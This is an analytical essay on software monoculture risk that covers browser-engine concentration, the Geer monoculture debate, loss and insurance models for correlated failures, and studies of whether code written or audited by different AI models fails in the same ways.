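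All this makes the advice of 2004 less useful today. Someone worried about a flaw in Blink could switch from Chrome to Firefox, but switching to Edge, Opera or Samsung Internet wouldn't help until that browser had the fix.

### Apple's rule for the iPhone

Switching browsers on the iPhone has usually made even less difference. Chrome and Firefox for the iPhone have used WebKit because of Apple's rule, with their own menus and features built around it.

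Apple defends the rule mainly on security grounds. An engine runs code from strangers and needs unusual privileges to run it quickly, so Apple would rather not give those privileges to other companies' engines. When Apple fixes a flaw in WebKit, one system update protects every browser on the phone, without the delays that affect Chromium-based browsers. But if Apple is slow to fix a flaw, people can't protect themselves by switching browsers.

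Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined this defence in its 2022 study of Apple's and Google's mobile businesses. It wrote that the evidence it had seen didn't suggest material differences in security between WebKit and rival engines. In March 2025, after a further investigation, it concluded that Apple's rule was holding back competition between mobile browsers. That October it gave both companies "strategic market status", which lets the regulator impose requirements on them.

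The European Union went further with its Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from requiring a particular browser engine. According to the law's preamble, a company that imposes its engine can decide what competing browsers can do. Apple has allowed other engines on iPhones in the EU since March 2024, but only if they meet its conditions, which include passing 90% of a large set of shared web tests. Ladybird reached that level in October 2025, and its founder, Andreas Kling, called the requirements "arbitrary", according to *Ladybird passing 90 percent web platform tests*.

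Apple's rule creates a monoculture on the iPhone, but it also protects the largest alternative to Blink. If every country abolished the rule, people would have more freedom to choose an engine, but more of them might end up using Blink. For example, if half of Safari's users then moved to browsers that run on Blink, Blink's share in the January figures would rise from about 76% to 85%, and H by engine would rise from 0.61 to 0.73.

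### Who pays for the alternatives?

Apple funds WebKit, but Gecko, the other major alternative to Blink, depends heavily on money from Google. Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox. In May 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of this came from Google. Google, which owns the dominant engine, therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

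The government had asked the court to weaken Google's hold on search by banning such payments. Muhlheim warned that a ban could put Firefox out of business. In September 2025 the judge let the payments continue but barred Google from making exclusive deals. Cheap AI audits have helped Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but Mozilla still needs money for the developers who fix them and keep up with new web features.

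Two younger engines have much smaller budgets. Servo began at Mozilla as an experimental engine written in Rust, and the Linux Foundation's European branch now hosts it. On 13 April 2026 the project released version 0.1.0 as a library that developers can build into other programs (Servo, 2026). The team said this was not yet a 1.0 release and that it had no plans to publish its demonstration browser in the same way. In March the project had made a record 530 changes to its code (Servo, 2026). It marked a year of its first donation-funded role in September and was still publishing regular updates in November (Servo).

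Ladybird is closer to being a browser for ordinary people. Its non-profit developer refuses to sell the default search setting, the source of most of Mozilla's money. In August the project gained one new sponsor, who gave $5,000. The first alpha came out on 23 November for macOS and Linux. In *Ladybird is now in alpha*, Kling (2026) invited people to attack it and wrote that "we make no promises about security today". *I built and briefly tested a pre-alpha version of Ladybird*, a user's post, gives planned dates of 2027 for a beta and 2028 for a stable release.

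Ladybird already works surprisingly well. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird's first alpha release*, found that it felt fast and that most of the sites he tried worked. At the end of August it scored 116 on a test of how quickly a browser restyles a changing page, compared with 104 for Chrome, 130 for Safari and 233 for Firefox. Its developers had worked specifically on this kind of task, and they described its scores on broader speed tests as modest compared with those of the mature engines.

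AI has made it easier to write a new browser engine. In February, Ladybird's developers began using AI agents to help move its code from C++ to Rust. When they replaced the part that reads a page's style rules, they ran the old and new versions side by side on all their tests and deleted the old one only when the results matched completely. They are also adding protection against flaws they haven't found. If an attacker corrupts a value in the memory that JavaScript uses, the browser now confines the damage to one region instead of letting the attacker reach the rest of the process.

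But Ladybird is less independent than its engine suggests. The project set out to write nearly everything itself, but has since adopted several shared libraries. It reports moving to curl for networking in September 2024 and replacing its own encryption code with OpenSSL that December. It also uses FFmpeg to play video. In August 2026 it switched its JPEG XL image support to a Rust library that Chrome and Firefox are also adopting. These choices are sensible for a small team, but they mean that a fourth engine would add variety in the parts that lay out pages and run JavaScript, and much less in the parts that handle images, video and encryption.

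### How browsers differ from other software

Browsers are unusually easy to switch. A person can install a second one in minutes, keep the first and use whichever works better on a given site. Even so, 90% of people used Internet Explorer when Firefox arrived, and about 70% still did four years later. A bank's accounting system is harder to replace, so a few alarming reports are unlikely to make the bank switch quickly. Users of other software may therefore move to safer products more slowly than browser users did. But banks have specialist staff who can compare suppliers' security, and most people choosing a browser don't.

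Compatibility also matters more for browsers than for most programs, because an engine has to display billions of pages that may never have been tested in it. Operating systems have a similar problem, since people want to keep their applications, but a scheduling program or a compression library mostly has to do its own job well. The compatibility pressure that ended Presto and EdgeHTML would be much weaker for such programs. If their markets became more concentrated after 2026, security would be a more plausible cause than it was for browser engines.

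Default settings helped Chrome too. It comes with most Android phones, as Safari does with iPhones, so many people use a browser they never chose. Developers, by contrast, usually have to select a library, although the libraries that AI coding assistants tend to pick may be starting to become defaults.

Finally, browsers are free but bring in money for each user, because search companies pay for the traffic. Chrome's popularity therefore helps pay for its security, whereas an open-source library's popularity usually doesn't.

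## When is one dominant codebase more dangerous than several?

Security researchers have argued since 2003 about how to weigh the benefits of sharing a dominant codebase against its largest failures. The dominant product in 2003 was Windows, which was notoriously insecure.

### The 2003 case against a Windows monoculture

*CyberInsecurity*, a report by Dan Geer and colleagues, came out in September 2003 through the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case. Geer, the lead author, lost his job the next day. His employer, the security firm @stake, did business with Microsoft, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

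The argument starts from two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. The first hits an irreplaceable machine, such as the computer that handles emergency calls. A country has few of these and can guard each one closely. The second, which the report calls cascade failure, spreads uncontrollably from one ordinary machine to the next. Nobody can guard every home and office computer that closely, and most of their users know little about security.

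Shared flaws make it easy for an attack to spread. Nearly all of these computers ran Windows, so the method a worm used to break into one would probably work on the next.

Spare machines add little protection against an attack if they all have the flaw it exploits. Suppose a company has two generators, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day for unrelated reasons. The chance that both fail that day is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. But if two servers have the same flaw, an attack that can reach both will take down both.

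Geer and colleagues recommended diversification. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in government or in any critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish how its programs communicate and to offer Office on rival systems, so that people could leave Windows without losing access to shared documents.

Parts of the report are out of date. In 2003, Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September, about one every six days. According to the report, many would probably go uninstalled because home users didn't understand them and operators of critical systems couldn't risk installing them casually. Automatic updates have since solved much of this problem for home users, but less of it for hospitals and power companies. The report also estimated that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as their competitors, but this was based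 on an assumption that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code, not on a count of actual flaws.

The case against monoculture doesn't depend on that estimate. Geer told InternetNews that an all-Linux monoculture would be just as bad. AI auditing can improve a codebase, but its users will still share whatever flaws remain.

### How alike are two Windows machines?

Marcus Ranum, a security engineer known for early work on firewalls, replied that there was no monoculture because each computer had its own mix of patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software. In a mailing-list post, Ranum (2005) called the concept "ridiculous" and warned that more varied systems cost far more to administer.

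Geer (2004) argued in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* that a monoculture is dangerous when enough machines share a vulnerability, even if they aren't identical. He compared this to herd immunity, in which a disease dies out once enough of a population is immune, even though some members could still catch it.

Suppose each infected machine tries to infect five others before somebody cleans it. The worm spreads if more than a fifth of machines are vulnerable, because each infection then causes more than one new infection on average. Below that threshold, it dies out. The differences in settings and patches that Ranum points to could therefore stop a worm completely, but only if they leave fewer than a fifth of machines vulnerable. With these numbers, limiting an operating system to half of all machines wouldn't be enough by itself.

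By 2010, Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, had moved closer to Ranum's view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier noted that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Schneier also thought diversity had more drawbacks than the 2003 argument had allowed for, because one operating system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each of them less well. Two systems also provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to protect the systems people already had.

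In a companion piece that same year, Ranum pointed out that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for 15 years and the internet was still working, according to a summary by Securosis, a security research firm. Securosis agreed, and credited companies' skill at restoring systems from backups. It added that most attackers wanted to steal data unnoticed, so they had no reason to knock out millions of machines. A reader replied that the danger could return if a country set out to destroy another's infrastructure. The internet's survival is therefore weaker evidence of resilience than it looks, because it also depended on what attackers wanted.

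The networking specialist Scott Bradner (2004) raised a more practical objection. He accepted that if an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, any one flaw would put only about 10% of its machines at risk. But he thought it would be next to impossible to find more than three suitable systems, so he called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". This objection is weaker for software that AI can help people write with little effort, such as small libraries.

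### Which attacks does variety stop?

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put almost exactly the same software on all its new desktop computers. It asked for advice, and experts met that October to discuss the security risks. Two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not to be confused with Bruce Schneier), wrote up the findings. The report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three kinds:

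| Kind of attack | What the attacker uses | Effect of standardising on one system |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Helps, because experts can set up one version carefully |
| Technology | A flaw in the software's design or code | Hurts, because one exploit works on every machine |
| Trust | The trust that machines on a network place in each other | Helps, because there are fewer different ways in |

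The experts believed that configuration mistakes caused most break-ins, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead. But they expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software itself once the easy mistakes were gone, and they wanted a defence ready by then.

That defence was automated diversity, which makes copies of the same program differ in ways their users never notice. An exploit often has to know where certain code is in memory. If each machine puts that code somewhere different, an exploit written for one machine will usually jump to the wrong place on another and crash the program instead of taking control of it. Windows Vista did this for the operating system, unlike its predecessor, XP. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported Microsoft's plan to add it, and judged that the economics of standardising still persuaded companies more than the security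 risks did.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity was a very sensible defence. But it works only with some probability, and a crash is itself a serious failure in a system that has to keep running. A worm that crashed every hospital's computers would do enormous harm even if it never controlled any of them.

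In *Risks of Monoculture* (Communications of the ACM, 2004), Mark Stamp considered a stronger version, in which each copy of a program would do the same job with substantially different code. All the copies might still contain the same kind of flaw, but an attacker would probably need a different exploit for each. Stamp acknowledged that this would raise hard questions about development, performance and maintenance.

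Neither method helps when the flaw is in a shared standard, because every program that follows the standard must behave the same way. But Geer warned against confusing standards with shared code. When researchers found flaws in many products that used SNMP, a network-management standard, he blamed the fact that almost everyone had used the same compiler to generate the code that handled the standard's complicated data format. Several independently written versions might not have failed together.

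The experts acknowledged that they had no data on how common each kind of attack was. The balance may be different now because AI models are especially good at finding flaws in code, the kind that a monoculture spreads most widely. If this helps attackers more than defenders, the case for standardising is weaker than it was in 2007.

### How much safer does the dominant codebase have to be?

A simple model can quantify the trade-off. Suppose k codebases each run on an equal share of the world's machines. Each codebase has a probability p of failing in a given year, and when one fails, every machine running it goes down. S is the share of all machines that go down.

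If each codebase has a probability p = 5% of failing, and the loss is $1,000 million × S, where S is the share of machines that fail, then the expected loss with one codebase is 5% of $1,000 million, or $50 million. With ten equally used codebases, each has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million loss, so the expected total is again $50 million. Concentration therefore does not change the average loss when harm is proportional to the number of machines that fail. In that case, a single codebase that fails slightly less often is the better choice.

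The result changes if harm grows faster than the number of machines that fail together. This can happen when failures overwhelm a repair team. Suppose a team repairs one machine an hour. If ten machines fail on ten different days, they are down for a total of 10 hours. If all ten fail together, the last has to wait 10 hours for its repair, and the total is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 hours. If a hundred fail together, the total is 5,050 hours. Ten times as many machines cause about 92 times as much downtime, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number that fail together.

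Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated failures, diversification and information security risk*, built a more detailed model on this idea. In their model, a firm can spend money on preventing attacks, running more varied software, or employing staff to repair the damage. Identical software has benefits because compatible machines work better together. But a firm that considers only those benefits will buy too much of the same software, because it ignores the long queue for repairs after a shared failure.

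To represent this kind of harm, let the loss be 1,000 × S². A failure of every machine still costs 1,000, but a failure of a tenth of them costs 10 instead of 100. The average of S² depends on how much S varies from year to year, which statisticians measure by its variance:

variance of S = p(1 − p) × [1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r]

Here r is the correlation between the failures of any two codebases, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The factor before the brackets is the variance for a single codebase, and the brackets give the fraction of it that remains after spreading machines over k codebases. Adding codebases shrinks 1/k, which reflects failures specific to each codebase, but can't remove r, which reflects failures they share.

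The average of S² is this variance plus p², the square of the average. With p at 5%, the variance for one codebase is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. For ten independent codebases, the variance is a tenth of that, so the expected loss is 1,000 × (0.00475 + 0.0025) = 7.25. If r is 0.3, the bracketed factor is 0.37 instead of 0.1, and the expected loss is about 20.1.

A single codebase takes down either everything or nothing, so its expected loss is 1,000 times its chance of failing. That chance has to fall from 5% to about 0.7% to match ten independent codebases, or to about 2.0% if r is 0.3.

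| Number of equal codebases | Expected loss if independent | A single codebase matches this at | Expected loss if r = 0.3 | A single codebase matches this at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| 2 | 26.3 | 2.6% | 33.4 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 18.3 | 1.8% | 27.8 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 7.25 | 0.7% | 20.1 | 2.0% |

Going from one independent codebase to two almost halves the expected loss, so Schneier was too pessimistic about small amounts of diversity, at least for this kind of harm. Bradner's three operating systems would provide most of the benefit of ten. Geer and colleagues' limit of 50% would reduce the danger but not eliminate it. If r is 0.3, even an unlimited number of codebases would leave an expected loss of about 17.

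When codebases have unequal shares, H replaces 1/k in the formula. Four equal and independent codebases have an H of 0.25 and an expected loss of 14.4. If one of them has 85% of machines and the others have 5% each, H rises to 0.73 and the expected loss to 37.2, so having four products gives society little protection when nearly everyone uses the same one.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions, and the 5% is invented. Squaring S may also exaggerate the harm of large failures. Some losses, such as the cost of notifying people whose data was stolen, are closer to proportional to S, and one patch can repair a failure that everyone shares. If the loss grew with S to the power of 1.5, a single codebase with a 1.9% chance of failure would have the same expected loss as ten independent ones, compared with 0.7% when S is squared. The model also treats all failures in the same year as simultaneous.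 If independent failures never overlapped, the expected loss for ten codebases would be 5 rather than 7.25.

The model can also account for Ranum's objection. If an attack reaches only 1% of the machines that run a codebase, every proportional loss shrinks to a hundredth and every squared loss to a ten-thousandth. The break-even figures stay the same, because each kind of loss shrinks by the same factor with one codebase as with ten. But the danger might then be too small to worry about, in which case Ranum would be right in practice.

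Anyone worried about the very worst failures needs to know what causes the correlation between codebases as well as its size, r. If r is 0.3 because a rare event takes down all ten codebases at once, they all fail together in about 1.6% of years. If r is 0.3 because a more frequent event gives each codebase a 50% chance of failing, they all fail together in only about 0.006% of years. Total failure is more than 200 times as likely in the first case, even though p, r and the expected squared loss are the same in both.

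Companies have already accepted a trade like this for email. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, says most companies ran their own mail servers worse than Microsoft runs its hosted service. By moving to Microsoft, they exchanged frequent minor breakdowns, each limited to one company, for an occasional outage that hits all of them together. Few updated their emergency plans to reflect this. The trade could still be a good one, but better management isn't enough to show that it is. If harm grows with the square of the loss and there are ten independent alternatives, Microsoft's service would have to fail about a seventh as often as the servers it replaced for the trade to be worthwhile.

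### Why a company may prefer what is dangerous for everyone

With the same numbers, a single organisation can be safer using one system than several. Suppose a company uses ten different systems, each with an independent 5% chance of a break-in each year, and an attacker who breaks into any one of them can steal all its data. The chance that all ten survive the year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the company has about a 40% chance of losing its data. If it used one system for everything, the chance would be 5%.

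An attacker needs only one of the ten ways into the company. Schneier wrote that a diverse network can be less secure because attackers can choose its weakest part. The Air Force's advisers made the same point about machines that trust each other.

Some variety in software adds weaknesses without adding resilience. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) describes web applications built from many languages and components, where a flaw in any of them can expose the whole application. Rich calls this false diversity, because no part keeps working when another fails. A mix of desktop operating systems is different, since staff on one system may be able to keep working when an attack takes down the other.

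So a company that mainly fears data theft is much better off with one system than with ten, while a company that mainly fears a complete shutdown is much better off with ten, because all ten would have to fail. A company can also change this trade-off by limiting what each system can reach. If breaking into one of ten systems exposes only a tenth of the data, the company expects to lose 5% of its data a year whether it runs one system or ten.

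Much of the disagreement between Geer and the critics comes from confusing these two levels. For data theft, the best arrangement may be for each company to standardise on a single codebase that differs from other companies' codebases. If ten companies of equal size do this, each has only a 5% chance of a break-in. Because their failures are independent, the expected squared loss across all ten is 7.25, instead of 50 if they all shared one codebase.

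Companies have little reason to choose less popular software. Popular software has more support and more trained staff available, and a company that picks something else pays the extra cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to others. Stamp called this a "tragedy of the (security) commons".

Scott Charney of Microsoft defended an individual organization's choice to standardize when he debated Geer in 2004. His example, according to a report carried by Information Security News, was Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s. Any Southwest pilot or mechanic could work on any of its planes, which saved money on training. Regulators could ground the whole fleet with one order, but Southwest considered the savings worth that risk. This is a reasonable decision for one airline, because its passengers could fly with another. If every airline flew only 737s, the same order would leave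 the country with almost no flights.

Geer replied in the same debate that some organisations will always fail to patch, and that their infected machines can cause trouble across the internet, IT World Canada reports. "I don't care what you get. I just don't want it," he said. People who use different software are at least safe from catching the same infection.

Making software companies pay for the harm they cause might bring their interests closer to society's. Geer and colleagues argued that a company that locks customers into its product should bear responsibility when the product fails everywhere. Stamp cautioned that only the richest suppliers may be able to afford such liability. If so, liability could leave fewer codebases in use.

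### Why shared software is hard to insure

Insurance works by pooling losses that rarely happen together. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 5% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, $11 million will cover all the claims in more than 99% of years. If all the clients run the same software and fail together, the expected payment is still $5 million, but the insurer needs $100 million to cover a year when they do. Keeping that much money available is expensive, so it charges higher premiums.

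Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, studied correlation at two levels. Internal correlation is the tendency of one firm's computers to fail together. It makes the firm's losses more erratic, which affects its demand for insurance. Global correlation is the same tendency across different firms, and it affects the premium an insurer has to charge. A dishonest employee can damage many systems in one firm without affecting other firms, so internal correlation is high and global correlation is low. A worm that attacks popular software raises both.

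Their other paper that year, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance*, used the two levels to work out when an insurance market can exist. A software monoculture makes such a market less likely, because the firms that most need protection from a shared failure would all need an insurer to cover them at once.

Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure correlation from honeynets, which are networks of decoy computers that record attacks. They obtained only rough estimates of the range. Their data described how attacks vary over time, which isn't quite the r in the model above. Two codebases could receive attacks on the same days and still resist different attacks.

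Insurers worldwide collect more than $16 billion a year in cyber insurance premiums and have promised to pay up to nearly $3 trillion in claims, according to CyberCube, which models these risks for the industry. Claims of just 1% of that limit would equal almost two years of premiums. Insurers can spread earthquake risk by covering buildings in different countries, but this works much less well for software because the same code runs everywhere.

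The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance research group, cites an extreme hypothetical scenario from Lloyd's in which an attack on a financial payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion. The association concludes that insurers can't deal with such risks alone. If that is right, governments or the victims would bear much of the cost of a very large failure, and companies couldn't rely on insurance prices to show the full danger of choosing the same software.

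### What could AI auditing change?

AI auditing most directly affects p, the chance that a codebase fails. Suppose each flaw in a codebase has the same small, independent chance of causing a failure. To match ten independent rivals that each have a 5% chance of failing, a single codebase would need about 86% fewer flaws than each of them. If the rivals' failures are correlated, with r at 0.3, it would need about 61% fewer. ISRG guesses that well-resourced projects could remove perhaps 95% of their existing flaws, which would be enough in both cases if the rivals removed none.

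But the rivals can use AI too, as Firefox has. If each rival halves its chance of failing to 2.5%, the single codebase has to reach 0.3% to match ten independent rivals, or about 1.0% if r is 0.3. A drop in the number of flaws in the dominant codebase therefore doesn't by itself show that concentration has become safer, because that depends on how much better the codebase is than the ones people would otherwise use.

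In 2004 Stamp considered whether a codebase might become dominant because it was the most secure, and rejected the idea because computer security in general was so bad. AI could make the idea more plausible, but it could also make popular codebases bigger targets, since attackers choose where to search. Stamp thought this choice made the case for variety even stronger in computing than in biology.

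Any improvement in p also has to last. Geer (2003) observed in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* that farm monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser. A dominant codebase may similarly need a new search for vulnerabilities every time a stronger model appears, and its users would depend on the owner continuing to pay for these searches.

AI may also change r, because codebases that the same models write and check could keep the same flaws. It may also change what share of a codebase's users an attack reaches. An attacker with a capable model could adapt an exploit to many different configurations, which would weaken the protection that Ranum described. But automatic patching could close the flaw on most machines before the attack arrived.

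Nobody has reliably measured any of these quantities. The 2026 figures cover flaws found, patches released and exploits built in tests, but not the yearly chance that a codebase fails across most of its users. Such failures are rare, so even a long record would contain only a few. Whether ten codebases are better than one depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of a failure, which nobody has established either.

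Insurers could collect some of the missing evidence. If they recorded which codebase and flaw led to each claim, researchers could see how often claims from different firms had the same cause, and how often different codebases failed at the same time. Researchers could also check whether firms took longer to recover when many others were down.

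## Do different codebases fail independently when the same AI models write and check them?

Ten codebases protect against a very large failure only if a single attack or mistake can't bring down most of them. This is why the loss model is so sensitive to r, the correlation between their failures.

Nobody has measured r for products in everyday use, but researchers have studied a simpler version of the question for 40 years. They have several programmers write the same program separately, then count how often the programs fail on the same input.

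### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The question mattered to engineers because of N-version programming, in which a computer runs several separately written versions of a program and accepts the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its programs disagreed.

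*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 241 results per test. To qualify, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted 28th version.

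Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and on two of those, eight failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Even programs written at different universities failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests and one from Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same tests, but they both failed on 325.

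About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the points also form a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification.

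The experiment offers some support to both sides of the monoculture debate. Knight and Leveson firmly rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, but no test broke more than eight of the 27. If 27 companies had each used a different program, the worst test would have stopped about 30% of them, whereas any input that broke a program they all shared would have stopped every company.

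The failures are rare, but that is less reassuring for security than for reliability, because attackers look for the input that does the most damage rather than choosing inputs at random.

### Why do separate teams make the same mistakes?

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors never communicate, just because some inputs are harder than others.

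Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two programs both fail is:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is how often programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than that.

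Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the other 1% causes a tenth of all teams' programs to fail. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, even though the teams had no contact.

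Littlewood and Miller later extended this model to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For AI models as for human teams, the benefit of variety therefore depends more on whether they find different inputs hard than on whether they work separately.

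### Shared code inside rival products

Real products can also fail together because they contain the same code. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) used about 15 years of entries in the US government's vulnerability database to see how often 11 operating systems had the same flaws. They compared all 55 pairs of systems, which included versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD, and left out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that required local access to the machine. More than half the pairs shared at most one of the remaining flaws. Close relatives, such as two versions of Windows, shared many more.

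This is good evidence that operating systems from different families can provide real variety. But the database covers only discovered flaws, and leaving out applications removes one of the main places where rival systems share code.

Chrome and Firefox have different engines, but both used Google's libwebp library to display WebP images, so switching from Chrome to Firefox did not protect users from a flaw in libwebp. A malicious image could make the library write past the end of a table it used for decompression, which could let an attacker run code in the browser. Google fixed Chrome on 11 September 2023 and warned that attackers were already using the flaw. Mozilla fixed Firefox the next day.

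Edge, Opera and many desktop applications built with Electron needed fixes too. Google had first listed the problem as a flaw in Chrome, so makers of other programs could easily miss that it applied to them. H by browser engine was about 0.6 in the January 2026 figures, but it is 1 for a library that every browser contains.

### Do programs written by different AI models fail together?

AI has made Knight and Leveson's experiment cheap to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original missile specification to 23 models running in five AI coding tools. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 qualifying tests and went on to the million-test trial.

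| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Most programs failing on one test | 8 | at least 16 |

Ron and colleagues don't report the last figure, but it follows from their count of pairs that failed on exactly the same tests. At least a third of the AI programs could therefore fail on the same input, about the same share as in 1986. These 16 programs included some in each of the three languages.

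Most of the failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a long, thin triangle, the first circle can be far larger than the second.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests. Voting couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

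*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, so its results are less likely to reflect an unusually tempting mistake in a single specification. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages. The researchers kept only programs that passed three basic tests, then compared where the faulty ones failed. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance. For unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%.

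In the same study, majority voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the benefit it would have had if the programs failed independently. Groups that included different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

Some of the apparent variety was superficial. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged.

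Nogueira and colleagues tested mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, so it isn't clear what happens as models improve. In their tests, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on general questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, but different models could still share the ones that remain.

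These results weaken the hope that private AI-written replacements for shared libraries would have thousands of different sets of flaws. If most companies use the same model to write them, many replacements may contain the same mistake. H wouldn't show this, because it counts each replacement as a separate codebase.

However, the experiments measured wrong answers, not break-ins. Two programs with the same faulty calculation may need different exploits if they store their data differently, and many wrong answers are useless to an attacker. The correlation between exploitable flaws could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

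### Do AI audits find the same flaws?

Most important codebases predate AI, so for now their owners use AI more to find old flaws than to rewrite the code. If they all use the same few models, their audits might all miss the same kinds of flaws.

The evidence seems contradictory. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the Linux kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable because of "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (TechRadar, *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*). The project's rules now tell people to treat any bug they find with AI's help as public. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says several researchers tend to report such bugs around the same time, often on the same day.

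In November, the security company Echo reported almost no overlap between models. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes how it had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects with the same harness. After removing duplicates, false alarms and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, Echo had 121 potential issues:

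| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model only | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three models | 1 |

Echo has an interest in this result. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes Echo as a software supply chain company, and Echo's co-founder used the findings to argue that running several models is only a start and companies must also keep delivering fixes. Echo hasn't named the projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't yet repeat the test.

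But Torvalds and Echo can both be right, because many people search Linux and Echo compared only three models. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 flaws and each search finds a random 50 of them. Two searches will share only two or three flaws on average. But if a hundred people each run one search, they will send in 5,000 reports covering about 994 flaws, so about 80% of the reports will be duplicates.

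Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so real searches produce more duplicates than random ones would, especially when people use the same model with similar instructions. Torvalds was describing people who used the same tools, while Echo deliberately chose different ones.

Echo's figures also give a rough estimate of how many issues all three models missed. On average, each model found about 48 issues, and any two had about 8 in common. If each had searched at random, the total would be about 48² ÷ 8, or roughly 290, and more than half would still be undiscovered. The true total is higher if the models tend to find the same easy flaws, and lower if each tends to find a different kind.

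### Chance misses and lasting blind spots

A model can miss a flaw by chance and find it on the next attempt. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six known flaws. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts and Kimi K2 in none. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once and missed the same flaw in its other two attempts. Chance may also explain some of the differences between models in Echo's test, and repeated searches with one model might have found some of the issues that only another model reported.

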